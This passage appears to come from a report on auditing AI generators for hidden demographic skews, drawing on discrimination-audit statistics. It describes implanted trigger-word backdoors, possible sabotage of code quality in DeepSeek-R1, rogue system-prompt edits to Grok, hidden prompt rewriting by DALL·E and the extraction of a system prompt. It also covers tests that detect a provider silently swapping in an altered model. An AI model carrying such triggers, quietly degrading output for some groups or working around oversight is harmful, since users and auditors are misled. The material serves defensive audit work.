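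In their preferred model, Kline and Walters estimate that 17% of employers discriminate by race. With ten applications per job, their method would detect 7% to 10% of the discriminating employers while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the others. Among 1,000 employers, that means 12 to 17 would be flagged correctly and fewer than two wrongly. An ordinary test at the 1% level would flag many more employers, most of them wrongly.

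#### Applying the method to phrases

In an audit of a generator, each phrase takes the place of an employer, and the trigger and control wordings replace the two racial groups. The auditor first compares the spread of the measured effects with the spread that chance would produce. With 250 pictures per wording, 30% of them showing women, chance alone gives the measured effects a standard deviation of about 4.1 percentage points. If the standard deviation across 1,000 phrases is 5.1 points, the true effects must vary too. Because variances add, the standard deviation of the true effects is about 3 points (the square root of 5.1² − 4.1²).

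This also corrects the estimates for individual phrases. If the true effects follow a bell curve around zero, the best estimate for a phrase with a measured fall of 10 points is about 3.5 points, and the rest is probably luck. The bell curve is a risky assumption, though, because it makes very strong triggers seem almost impossible. Kline and Walters found that most employers barely discriminated while a few did so heavily, and an implanted trigger among ordinary phrases would be an even more extreme case.

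The auditor then has to decide which phrases to follow up. Kline and Walters show that the best rule is to investigate when the probability of discrimination exceeds a threshold set by the costs of the two kinds of error:

> threshold = cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed case)

If wrongly accusing a company of tampering in public is nine times as bad as missing a real skew, the auditor should make the accusation only when the probability of a skew is above 90%. Retesting a phrase takes little effort. If a wasted retest is a ninth as bad as a missed skew, the auditor should retest any phrase whose probability of triggering a skew is above 10%.

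The method requires comparable phrases, meaning that the auditor has no prior reason to suspect one more than another. A phrase named by a whistleblower shouldn't be grouped with words from a dictionary. The auditor should also analyse excess trigger effects, because most ordinary phrases probably have some small effect. Otherwise, the auditor will correctly conclude that many phrases matter but learn nothing about tampering.

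The ensemble is also much better at detecting a skew triggered by many phrases than one triggered by a single phrase. A single phrase with a 5-point effect adds only 0.025 to a variance of about 17, which is too little to notice. If all 200 phrases on a topic have that effect, they add about 4, which would be clearly visible. For the same reason, CrowdStrike's study would be more useful with a table of all 121 rates. Readers could then see whether the rates vary more than expected by chance, and whether the politically sensitive configurations account for the excess variation.

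### Automated detectors

Some programs look for skews without being told which attribute to check. OpenBias has a language model write prompts and suggest possible biases, generates pictures from the prompts, and asks a vision-language model about each picture. When Naseh and colleagues ran it on their altered "doctor" and "reading" model, it generated about 22,000 pictures but didn't rank race among the most biased attributes.

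A likely reason is that few of the prompts contained both trigger words. If 1% of them did, a 62-point increase in the share of dark-skinned people for those prompts would raise the overall share by about 0.6 points. A 5-point skew with an equally rare trigger would change it by 0.05 points.

AutoDebias, the detector by Cai and colleagues, appears to do far better than OpenBias. They report that it averages 91.6% accuracy across five categories when it examines ten pictures. OpenBias averages 31.1%, but it has results for only two of those categories, general biases and headwear. AutoDebias averages 97.5% on those two.

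The benchmark has 17 implanted skews, but the supplement to the paper states that the detection test used five of them, including the dark-skinned doctor, a bald president and a dentist with a moustache. Several features made detection easier:

- The prompts already contained the trigger words, so the program had to name the skewed attribute, not find the trigger.
- People selected pictures that showed only the implanted attribute.
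- The skews in the benchmark were very strong, with most of the attributes appearing in over 80% of the altered models' pictures.
- The instructions told the vision-language model that the pictures "must contain biases", and the paper reports no false-alarm rate for untampered models.

The paper's main text and supplement also give different thresholds for flagging an attribute. In the main text, the attribute's share must exceed the expected share by 60 points. The supplement gives 30 points as the default and reports that the F1 score falls from 88.7% to 61.3% at 60 points. F1 combines the share of real skews found with the share of findings that are real. The 91.6% therefore probably belongs to the 30-point threshold.

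Even a 30-point threshold is far too high to detect the "annual report" skew, and lowering it to 5 points wouldn't help, because each category had only 30 pictures. If the true share of men is 70% and there is no skew, chance alone will push the share in a set of 30 pictures more than 5 points above 70% over a quarter of the time.

*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* comes closer to searching for triggers. A language model writes prompts that don't mention the attribute, and classifiers steer it towards words that make the attribute more common in the images. The classifiers need the image generator's internal signals, so an auditor with only black-box access can't use the method. The method also looks for the most skewed prompts, so "annual report" would rank well below many ordinary wordings even if someone had implanted it as a trigger.

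Detectors like these are most useful for suggesting candidates for the first stage of a search.

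## Whether a measured gap shows a preference: the Heckman–Siegelman dispute

Even a gap far too large to be chance may not show that the decision-maker prefers one group. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes the two motives economists usually distinguish. In taste-based discrimination, employers value equally productive workers differently because of their identity. In statistical discrimination, they use identity as a clue to productivity they can't observe. A résumé experiment measures the combined effect of the two, and US law forbids both. In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that matched applicants can fare differently even when employers neither dislike a group nor believe it is less productive on average.

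They were re-examining in-person audits from three cities, in which Black and White testers applied for the same jobs. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, gives the results:

| City | Audits | Same outcome for both | Only the White tester got the job | Only the Black tester got the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 197 | 85.8% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Washington | 241 | 75.1% | 19.1% | 5.8% |
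| Denver | 145 | 86.9% | 4.8% | 8.3% |

Heckman sees only a slight preference for White testers in these results. That is fair for Chicago and Denver, where McNemar's test finds no significant difference. It is not fair for Washington, where 46 pairs favoured the White tester and 14 the Black tester, a highly significant difference. In most of Washington's "same outcome" pairs, neither tester got the job, which is little evidence about preference. The objection about unseen qualities is more serious, because it could apply even to a gap as clear as Washington's.

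### How equal treatment can produce a gap

Suppose an employer invites every applicant whose total quality exceeds a threshold. Part of that quality is visible on the résumé, and the auditor makes this part identical for both groups. The rest, such as reliability, is unseen. The employer believes that unseen quality has the same average in both groups but varies more in group 2.

Let *q* be the value of the visible qualifications, *c* the threshold and *u* the unseen quality. The employer invites the applicant if *q* + *u* > *c*, or equivalently if *u* > *c* − *q*. If *u* follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the probability of an invitation is Φ[(*q* − *c*)/σ], where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, adds a term γ for discrimination, which is negative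 if employers mark group 2 down:

> rate for group 1 = Φ[(*q* − *c*) / σ₁]
>
> rate for group 2 = Φ[(*q* + γ − *c*) / σ₂]

With no discrimination (γ = 0) and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, the rates are:

| Résumé | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the threshold | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above the threshold | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The employer applies the same standard to everyone, but appears to favour group 2 when the résumés are weak and group 1 when they are strong, because unseen qualities vary more in group 2. An applicant with a weak résumé needs unusually good unseen qualities to succeed, and these are more common in group 2. An applicant with a strong résumé fails only because of unusually bad ones, which are also more common in group 2.

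The same arithmetic can hide real discrimination. If employers mark group 2 down by 0.25 units, both groups have a rate of 15.9% with the weak résumé, so the audit shows no gap. With the strong résumé, the gap is almost 12 points, but it would be only about 7 if both groups varied equally.

According to these formulas, a callback rate below 50% means that the résumés fall short of the threshold, as they do in most résumé experiments, so the group whose unseen quality varies more has the advantage. Researchers rarely know which group that is. Early theories suggested that unseen quality varied more among Black applicants, while Heckman suggested that greater variation among White applicants could explain the audit results.

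### Neumark's correction

Neumark showed that researchers can estimate how much the variation in unseen qualities differs between groups if they send résumés of different quality. Improving a résumé affects the outcome less when unseen qualities vary more, so researchers can compare how much the same improvement helps each group.

In the example with the penalty, improving the résumé by two units raises group 1's rate from 15.9% to 84.1%, a move from −1 to +1 on the bell curve. Group 2's rate rises from 15.9% to 72.6%, a move from −1 to +0.6. Group 1 moves by 2 and group 2 by 1.6, so group 2's standard deviation must be 2/1.6 = 1.25 times group 1's. The midpoint of the move is 0 for group 1 and −0.2 for group 2. Multiplying −0.2 by 1.25 gives the penalty, −0.25.

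This works only if employers value the qualifications equally in both groups. If they gave group 2 less credit for the same degree, the better résumé would help group 2 less, and the researcher would mistake this for greater variation. Researchers who vary several qualifications can partly test the assumption, because the ratio between the effects in the two groups should be the same for each qualification. However, a small study could easily pass this test even if the assumption were false.

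Neumark applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, in which better résumés raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names. The correction increased the estimated gap from about 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6, depending on which data and résumé details he used. Greater variation among Black applicants seemed to hide part of the discrimination. But the standard error rose from less than 1 point to about 4, and the difference in variation was not statistically significant. The results don't suggest that unequal variation created the original gap, but they are weak evidence that the true gap is larger.

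### Ten studies reanalysed

Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to six job studies and four rental housing studies that had the necessary data. All 13 estimates from the job studies originally showed discrimination, but only six still did after the correction. All seven estimates from the housing studies still showed discrimination after it.

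The job results varied widely. In these examples, the gaps are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

| Group and country | Original gap | Corrected gap | Variation relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern, Sweden | −9.5 (0.9) | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Chinese, Canada | −5.3 (0.7) | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Pakistani, Canada | −7.3 (0.9) | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
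| Turkish, Belgium | −8.2 (3.4) | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Malay, Malaysia | −15.2 (1.8) | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |

Of the seven estimates that no longer showed discrimination, four changed sign, but only the Malaysian reversal was statistically significant. The Pakistani and Greek estimates from Canada stayed negative and were at least as large as before, but became too imprecise to be statistically significant. These results therefore don't show that half of the measured discrimination was spurious.

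The Malaysian figures are also hard to believe because they imply that unseen quality varied nine times as much among Chinese applicants as among Malay ones. More likely, employers valued the same qualifications differently in the two groups, which would violate the correction's central assumption.

Neumark and Rich suggest that the housing results held up because landlords care mostly about ability to pay, which an enquiry can convey fairly completely. Response rates may be another reason, since unequal variation matters least in Neumark's formulas when rates are near 50%. Majority applicants received positive responses to 39–59% of housing enquiries, while their callback rates were 10–33% in five of the six job studies.

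### The same problem in a generator

The arithmetic applies to any outcome that depends on crossing a threshold, so it can apply to a generator even though a generator has no beliefs about unseen qualities. Suppose an image generator leans towards drawing engineers as men, random noise adds to or subtracts from that leaning, and the picture shows a woman when the total crosses a threshold. A phrase that makes the outputs more varied then moves the share of women towards 50%, even if the average leaning stays the same. For example, a quarter more variation would raise a share of 25% to 29.5%.

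A phrase that makes the outputs less varied has the opposite effect. If adding "annual report" led the generator to produce more standard corporate photographs and reduced the variation by 22%, the share of women among engineers would fall from 30% to 25% with no change in leaning.

#### Varying the strength of the prompt

To tell the two explanations apart, the auditor can use scenes that produce different shares of women with the control wording:

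| Share of women with "training manual" | With "annual report", if the leaning shifts towards men | With "annual report", if the outputs become less varied |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 44% | 50% |
| 70% | 65% | 75% |

The two explanations make the same prediction for scenes with 30% women and opposite predictions for scenes with 70%. With about 1,250 independent pictures per phrase from the 70% scenes, an audit would have 80% power to detect either predicted change. All the scenes should still show engineers, because an implanted skew might not affect other occupations.

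This is Neumark's method with scenes in place of qualifications. It needs a similar assumption, that moving the engineer from an oil rig to a classroom changes the leaning by the same amount with either phrase.

#### Token probabilities and temperature

Where a text service reports next-word probabilities, the auditor can measure the leaning directly. If the probability of "she" falls from 30% to 25% and "he" accounts for the rest, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of "she" fall from −0.85 to −1.10. The auditor can compare the log-odds under the two phrases across many scenes. If the phrase shifts the leaning, the log-odds will fall by about 0.25 in every scene, but if it reduces the variation, they will be multiplied by about 1.3, so scenes that already favour "she" will favour it more.

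Temperature, the setting that controls a text model's randomness, provides another check. In a choice between two words, the model divides the log-odds by the temperature. If the share of "she" is 30% at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 1.25 would increase the share to about 34%, and lowering it to 0.77 would reduce the share to 25%.

The auditor can therefore look for a temperature at which "training manual" gives the same results as "annual report" at the normal setting. Such a temperature usually exists for any one scene, so a single match is not evidence of reduced variation. But if the matching temperature, 0.77, also produces a match in scenes that favour "she" and for unrelated choices such as the engineer's home town, "training manual" is probably reducing variation in general. Image services rarely offer either of these checks, so an outside auditor will usually have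 to vary the scenes.

#### Models that accept or reject applicants

The original objection applies most directly to text models that give yes-or-no decisions. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" to about 91% of applications, and its "yes" rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White-sounding names. If the model's underlying scores followed a bell curve and varied about 10% more for Black-sounding names, that difference in spread alone would produce the whole gap. An instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, like the one Karvonen and Marks used, raises the threshold and could create a gap in the same way.

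Asking the model for a score, or reading its probability of "yes", avoids much of the problem. Neumark makes a similar point about audits of car prices, where discrimination is easier to identify because the outcome is an amount of money. A coarse scale helps less, because the score still has to cross a threshold to move from a 4 to a 5.

### Does the mechanism matter to users?

One reply is that users receive 25% women instead of 30% whichever mechanism is responsible. The trigger effect is a claim about the generator's output, not about any preference behind it. On this view, the objection limits what an auditor can say about the cause of a skew but doesn't undermine the finding that one exists.

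This is right if the audit uses the same kinds of prompts and settings as real users. It is less convincing if the auditor generalises to other prompts. A phrase that reduces variation would lower the share of women in some scenes and raise it in others, so its effect on users would depend on which scenes they request. The audit measured a 5-point drop, but the share of women might rise across the service as a whole.

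The reply also fails when unequal variation hides a skew. Suppose a phrase shifts the leaning towards men but also makes the outputs a quarter more varied. In scenes with 30% women, the two effects could cancel out exactly, and the auditor would find no gap. In scenes with 70% women, the same phrase would lower that share to about 62%.

A similar disagreement exists about employers. Neumark and Rich regard a gap caused by unequal variation as an artefact of sending nearly identical applicants, and say that a study matching the real mix of applicants would avoid the bias. In the threshold model, matching removes the bias completely only if the average applicant is at the threshold. If the average is one unit below it and visible quality has a standard deviation of 1, the gap in the earlier example shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.6. Matching the real mix still gives a better estimate of the gap,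 because real applicants would face those 2.6 points, but it doesn't show what causes them.

The mechanism also matters when choosing a remedy. Retraining a generator to reduce a preference for men would be the wrong fix if the phrase had only made its pictures more uniform.

### What a racial cue changes

Heckman and Siegelman accept that race can have an effect and ask whether audits measure it correctly. Other critics argue that the usual definition of that effect is mistaken. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the idea of detecting discrimination by changing the race of otherwise identical people. In this view, calling an act discrimination both describes it and judges it wrong. That judgment requires an account of the social practices that make up racial categories and a moral theory of fair treatment, and a difference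 in callback rates provides neither.

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) dispute the common defence that an experiment only has to change the race that the decision-maker perceives. In one of their examples, a prosecutor reads the files of two people arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. Even if the files are identical except for race, the prosecutor will find the Black person's presence there expected and the White person's unexpected. The same neighbourhood therefore means something different in each file. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) discusses the same objection to fairness tests for machine learning, which often assume that race can change while everything else about a person stays the same.

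Defenders of audits can answer that the experiment measures only the effect of a signal, such as a name, which is narrower than the effect of race. The signal's effect is well defined whatever race is, and defining it doesn't require imagining the same person with a different race.

#### One experiment, two effects

Leavitt (2026) argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that both sides wrongly assume a causal effect must hold everything else equal. A researcher can also compare a typical member of one group with a typical member of the other, letting traits such as language differ as they do in society. Random assignment lets the researcher estimate either effect.

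Leavitt illustrates this with an experiment in which Hispanic adults heard a political candidate speak and rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1. The candidate was either "Josh Martin", described as White, or "Josué Martínez", described as Latino. These are the average ratings when the speech included some Spanish:

| Candidate | American accent in Spanish | Native accent in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
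| White | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Latino | 0.49 | 0.62 |

With the accent held equal, the candidate's ethnicity made almost no difference to the ratings (an estimated effect of −0.01, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.03). But among real candidates for the US House who advertised in Spanish, 96% of White candidates had an American accent and 83% of Latino candidates had a native accent. Weighting the ratings by these shares gives about 0.50 for the White candidate and 0.60 for the Latino candidate, a difference of 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15).

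The calculation is sound, but almost all of the 0.10 comes from listeners' preference for a native accent, which they showed for both candidates. A listener who cared only about accent would produce the same result. The data can't settle whether this is an ethnic preference, because that depends on whether language is part of what makes someone Latino. The finding of no effect with everything else equal also applies only to the speeches with some Spanish. When the speech was entirely in English, listeners favoured the candidate they perceived as Latino by an estimated 0.14.

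#### Which audits each argument affects

| Audit | Unequal variation | Dispute over race as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with and without a phrase | Can create or hide a change in shares | Doesn't affect the comparison, because the auditor varies a phrase; it does affect what the racial labels mean |
| Yes-or-no decisions about named applicants | Can create or hide a gap | Limits the conclusion to the effect of the names |
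| Scores for named applicants | Much less of a problem | Limits the conclusion to the effect of the names |
| Change in a gap when a trigger is present | Depends on whether the model gives decisions or scores | Affects which applicants the auditor should compare |

As a practical example of the last row, suppose a trigger makes a hiring model mark down applicants who attended historically Black colleges. An auditor who changes only the names on otherwise identical résumés will find no trigger effect, because both résumés in each pair list the same college. Yet Black applicants would lose more jobs than White ones whenever the trigger was present.

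The auditor can catch this by combining each group of names with each type of college, with and without the trigger. Comparing applicants from the same type of college shows whether the trigger's effect depends on the name. Weighting the results by how often real Black and White applicants attend each type shows how the trigger would affect the two groups in practice. This weighting requires reliable figures on where applicants in each group studied.

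## Telling a deliberate skew from an accidental one

Suppose an audit shows that adding "annual report" to the prompt lowers the share of women among engineers by 5 percentage points more in the suspect model than in the reference model. Someone may have trained the model to do this, or it may have learned the skew from real annual reports full of male executives. Either could produce the same pictures, so auditors can rarely tell which happened from the pictures alone.

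A skew is deliberate only if someone made the change that caused it and wanted that effect. If a company rewrites its users' prompts and this causes a skew that nobody there foresaw, the rewriting is deliberate but the skew is accidental. Even a deliberate skew may have a good purpose.

A finding helps identify the cause only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose the auditor starts with a 1% probability that someone implanted the skew, then finds something ten times as likely with tampering as without it. The odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise it to about 50%. But findings often aren't independent. For example, a skew created by ordinary retraining will be missing from both the older version and the reference model for the same reason.

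### Ranking the evidence

Persistence across paraphrases is the weakest evidence, because it is expected of both deliberate and accidental skews. The backdoor triggered by "doctor" and "reading" still worked with "physician" and "studying", and a learned association would probably also extend to similar words. A skew that appears only with one exact phrase doesn't establish that someone added a text-matching rule, because Balestri found large differences between "a person" and "someone" in generators that nobody suspects have been tampered with.

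If a reference model lacks the skew, that is slightly better evidence that the skew is deliberate. The skew is then less likely to come from a general association in widely used training data, especially if several reference models lack it, but models also differ for reasons that aren't deliberate.

If a skew appears suddenly between versions, auditors can tell roughly when its cause arose, but providers change their services often. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 language-model services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a service has about a 19% chance of changing in any three months. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

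Some sudden changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, even though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

The strongest evidence of a deliberate skew that outputs usually provide is that an arbitrary combination of words triggers it. There is no obvious reason for "professor" and "cinematic" together to produce women, so a large effect would be suspicious if comparable models didn't show it. But a large search will turn up some strange pairs by chance, so the oddness of a pair counts as evidence only after new pictures confirm the effect.

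Training data, system prompts and internal records are stronger evidence than any of these. If the training data pairs "annual report" with altered pictures of engineers, the auditor can retrain the model without those pictures to see whether they cause the skew. Records of who added the pictures and why could then establish whether the skew was deliberate.

The chatbot Grok shows why records matter. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that someone had bypassed xAI's review process for such changes. xAI and its staff blamed two of Grok's three incidents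 with altered instructions that year on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Users could see that something had changed, but they couldn't have told an employee's edit from a bad update, and outsiders still have to trust the company's account of its own records.

### DALL·E 2 and the unfinished signs

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique for its image generator DALL·E 2. When a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving a race or gender, the pictures would better reflect the diversity of the world's population. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. OpenAI said it made the change "at the system level" but didn't explain how it worked. It could have retrained the model, selected among several pictures or edited the prompts.

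Users found a way to tell a deliberate skew from an accidental one by leaving a prompt unfinished, so that the generator would treat any word the system added to the end as the text of a sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) describes how Richard Zhang, of Adobe Research, asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a picture of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE".

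Offert and Phan (2022), in *A Sign That Spells*, report that another user, Andy Baio, got similar results on the day of the announcement.

These signs were good evidence of added text, because DALL·E 2 rarely drew readable words unless they were in the prompt. Retraining the model to show more Black women wouldn't explain why the word "BLACK" appeared on their signs. But the evidence was informal, since people tend to share striking examples and nobody reported how many signs had other words on them. An auditor could generate several hundred such pictures and the same number from the prompt "a dog holding a sign that says". If the system edits only prompts about people, demographic words should be much rarer on the dogs' signs.

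The signs showed the mechanism, but the evidence of intent came from OpenAI's own statements. A spokesperson told New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". This demographic change was deliberate and invisible to users. But OpenAI had announced that its purpose was to correct a bias early users had complained about, so the lack of detail about the method is poor evidence of a bad motive.

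Offert and Phan argue that OpenAI changed users' requests instead of fixing the model, and that the change mainly served the company as it prepared to sell the product. OpenAI could have had a commercial motive and also sincerely wanted to reduce bias, and an auditor can't tell from the pictures how much each mattered.

### "A group of" in DALL·E 3

OpenAI was more open about the next version. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) states that the company had "consciously chosen" to show more diverse people when a prompt didn't specify a group's composition. Without this step, the model disproportionately showed people who looked White, female and young. ChatGPT therefore rewrote vague prompts before they reached the image generator. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning or introduce new biases. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics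 to non-human things.

Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested the system in March and April 2024 for *Rendering misrepresentation*, a Brookings Institution commentary. The rewritten prompt began with "A diverse group" when they asked for "a group of rich people", but didn't mention diversity when they asked for "rich people". The words "a group of" seemed to trigger the diversity wording.

The pictures alone are weak evidence for this. Slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures of "a group of rich people" showed some diversity, and the 10 pictures of "rich people" generally lacked it. If the counts were 9 of 20 and 0 of 10, an exact test would give a p-value of about 0.01, but if one of the 10 were diverse, the p-value would be about 0.1. The rewritten prompts are better evidence because they contain the added wording.

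OpenAI's policy on prompts that leave a group's composition open helps explain why "a group of" acted as a trigger. An auditor who didn't know the policy might think someone had planted the phrase arbitrarily. But "rich people" also leaves the composition open, so the policy should have covered it too. Most likely, the policy was deliberate and the rewriting model accidentally applied it unevenly. OpenAI had also tested more thorough rewriting, which scored 75 to 77 on its internal evaluation, compared with 64 for the version it released. It chose the simpler version partly because it was faster.

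Rewritten prompts can also show which part of a system causes a skew. Baum and Villasenor made 20 pictures of "a successful person", and all of them seemed to show a young White man. None of the rewritten prompts mentioned race, gender or age, so the skew came from the image generator.

Some services don't reveal their instructions, so users try to extract them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that DALL·E 3 would reproduce its system prompt on request and that the text was identical across accounts. The match makes it less likely that the model invented the text, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed that the prompt was authentic.

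### Testing the rewriting separately

An auditor who can obtain the rewritten prompts can test their effect directly. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They took prompts for everyday scenes in the US, the UK, Australia and India, and sent both the originals and the versions rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 to two open image generators that don't rewrite prompts. The rewriting added kangaroos to Australian scenes and pubs to British ones. With the rewritten prompts, 13 to 15 distinctive words became significantly more common in descriptions of each generator's pictures, and only one or two became less common. But pictures of India included stereotyped clothing even with the original prompts, so the generators caused some of the stereotyping.

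The companies added the rewriting step deliberately, but the stereotypes were probably accidental. Similar stereotypes appeared in three systems from two companies, and Urman and colleagues attribute the similarity to shared data and training methods.

The auditor would first check whether the rewritten prompts for "annual report" mention men more often than those for "training manual". They would then send the original and rewritten prompts to an open generator to see whether the rewriting lowers the share of women in the output. These tests identify which part of the system causes the skew but don't show why it behaves that way.

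### DeepSeek: a side effect or sabotage?

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to explain why DeepSeek-R1 seemed to write less secure code for some politically sensitive groups. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to do this. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added political training to comply. The model may then have learned to associate names such as "Falun Gong" with bad qualities, which may have made its code worse when those names appeared. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour on unrelated tasks. The insecure code would then be an accidental result of deliberate political training.

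CrowdStrike tested the model without the filters in DeepSeek's own app, but this doesn't separate the two explanations, since a side effect and sabotage would both be in the model's weights. One published example favours a side effect slightly. The code for a financial institution in Tibet had security flaws but wasn't even valid code, and a saboteur would presumably want code that runs. Further tests could separate the explanations better:

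| Evidence | Expected from a side effect | Expected from sabotage of code |
|---|---|---|
| Other work for the same groups, such as translation | Also worse | Normal |
| Types of flaw | A mixture, including code that doesn't run | Repeated, exploitable flaws in working code |
| Training data | Political material, with no unusual code for these groups | Insecure code paired with the groups' names |
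| Versions saved during training | The flaws increase during political training | The flaws increase during training on the altered code |
| A similar model trained only on the political material | Also writes less secure code for these groups | No such change |

Outsiders can run the first two checks, but a careful saboteur could vary the flaws or make other work worse too. If the last experiment reproduced the effect, it would show that political training can cause insecure code, though not that it did so in DeepSeek-R1. All this assumes that the original effect is real, which the attempted replication didn't confirm.

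### Has the model changed?

If a skew appears suddenly, the auditor will want to know whether the model behind the service changed at the same time. Two tests can help determine this for language models.

#### Continuous checking by betting

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, treat evidence of a change as winnings from a bet. The auditor sends each prompt to the old and current models, and a program scores both answers from 0 to 1, for example by how toxic they are. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier answers how the two models differ and bets on the next pair:

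> new wealth = old wealth × [1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(current model's score)] / e^ε

The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. If the models differ by no more than the tolerance ε, the most change the auditor will accept, then expected wealth can't grow, and the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every batch and stop when wealth reaches 20, without the extra false positives that repeated checks cause in an ordinary test.

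Suppose the share of women in "annual report" pictures falls from 30% to 25% between versions. With zero tolerance and the best possible bet, the betting test would need just under 1,000 pairs of pictures on average, and about 1,400 for 80% power. The fixed-sample test needs 1,250 for the same power. The betting test usually finishes sooner but sometimes takes longer, and in practice the network also has to learn the best bet.

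A tolerance makes small changes hard to detect. In this example, the best bet increases wealth by only about 0.3% per pair, so a tolerance above about 0.003 would cancel the growth, and the test would almost never detect the 5-point fall. An auditor who wants to ignore changes of 1 or 2 points would do better with a fixed sample and a confidence interval.

The test requires a suitable scoring program, a steady supply of comparable prompts, and the old model's answers. An outside auditor must therefore save those answers or keep access to the old version.

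Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three language models and tested whether their answers had become more toxic. For Llama 3, the test detected even the smallest changes almost 80% of the time with 2,000 samples. False positives stayed below 5% for all three models. In a separate experiment on translation quality, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translator in nearly every run after 100 samples.

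The size of a change doesn't reveal intent. A copy of Llama 3 that researchers trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences became more toxic than a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse fewer requests.

#### Comparing ranks with a reference copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a service is running the open model it claims to run. The auditor needs a genuine copy of that model, run with the same settings. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from the copy, then scores each answer by how unlikely its words are according to the copy. If the service's answer scores higher than 73 of the copy's answers, its rank is 0.73. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the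 auditor checks with a standard statistical test.

The test requires only 100 requests to the service, but 10,000 answers from the copy. To see how it would cope with a provider that diverts only some requests to an altered model, Zhu and colleagues averaged its detection rate over every share from none to all:

| Change | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules | 86% to 90% |
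| Strong compression of the model (4-bit) | 39% to 64% |
| Mild compression (8-bit) | 5% to 13% |

When the same model ran on a different graphics card, the test flagged it 6% to 9% of the time, so small hardware differences may cause some false alarms. The test flagged two commercial services running Llama in 96% and 99% of trials.

#### Why a change isn't a skew

Many changes have nothing to do with how a model treats people. In the same study, an older test that compares answers character by character flagged a service running Mistral in every trial. The service left out the space at the start of each answer. After the team restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%. Chauvin and colleagues' tracking method detects very small changes, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

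The tests can also miss a skew. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors. If one ordinary prompt in 10,000 contains "annual report", a set of 100 prompts has only about a 1% chance of including that phrase. A skew present from the start wouldn't appear as a change. So an auditor who detects a change still has to measure the trigger effect in both versions.

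### What each finding can support

| Finding | Strongest conclusion about the cause |
|---|---|
| The phrase has a larger effect than in one reference model | The two systems treat the phrase differently, for unknown reasons |
| The effect is absent from several references, including the model from which the developer built this one | Something in later training or the surrounding system probably caused it, perhaps by accident |
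| The skew appears between two dated tests | Something changed in that period; the purpose is unknown |
| A test detects a changed model, but nobody has measured a skew | The service changed; this is no evidence of a demographic skew |
| An odd pair of words has a large effect that new pictures confirm and reference models lack | Tampering is plausible enough to justify asking for training data and records |
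| Demographic words that the user didn't write appear on signs or in rewritten prompts | The system probably adds them; the purpose is unknown |
| Rewritten prompts produce the skew in a separate generator and the originals don't | The rewriting can cause the skew, perhaps by accident |
| Retraining without certain examples removes the skew | Those examples contributed to it; who added them, and why, is unknown |
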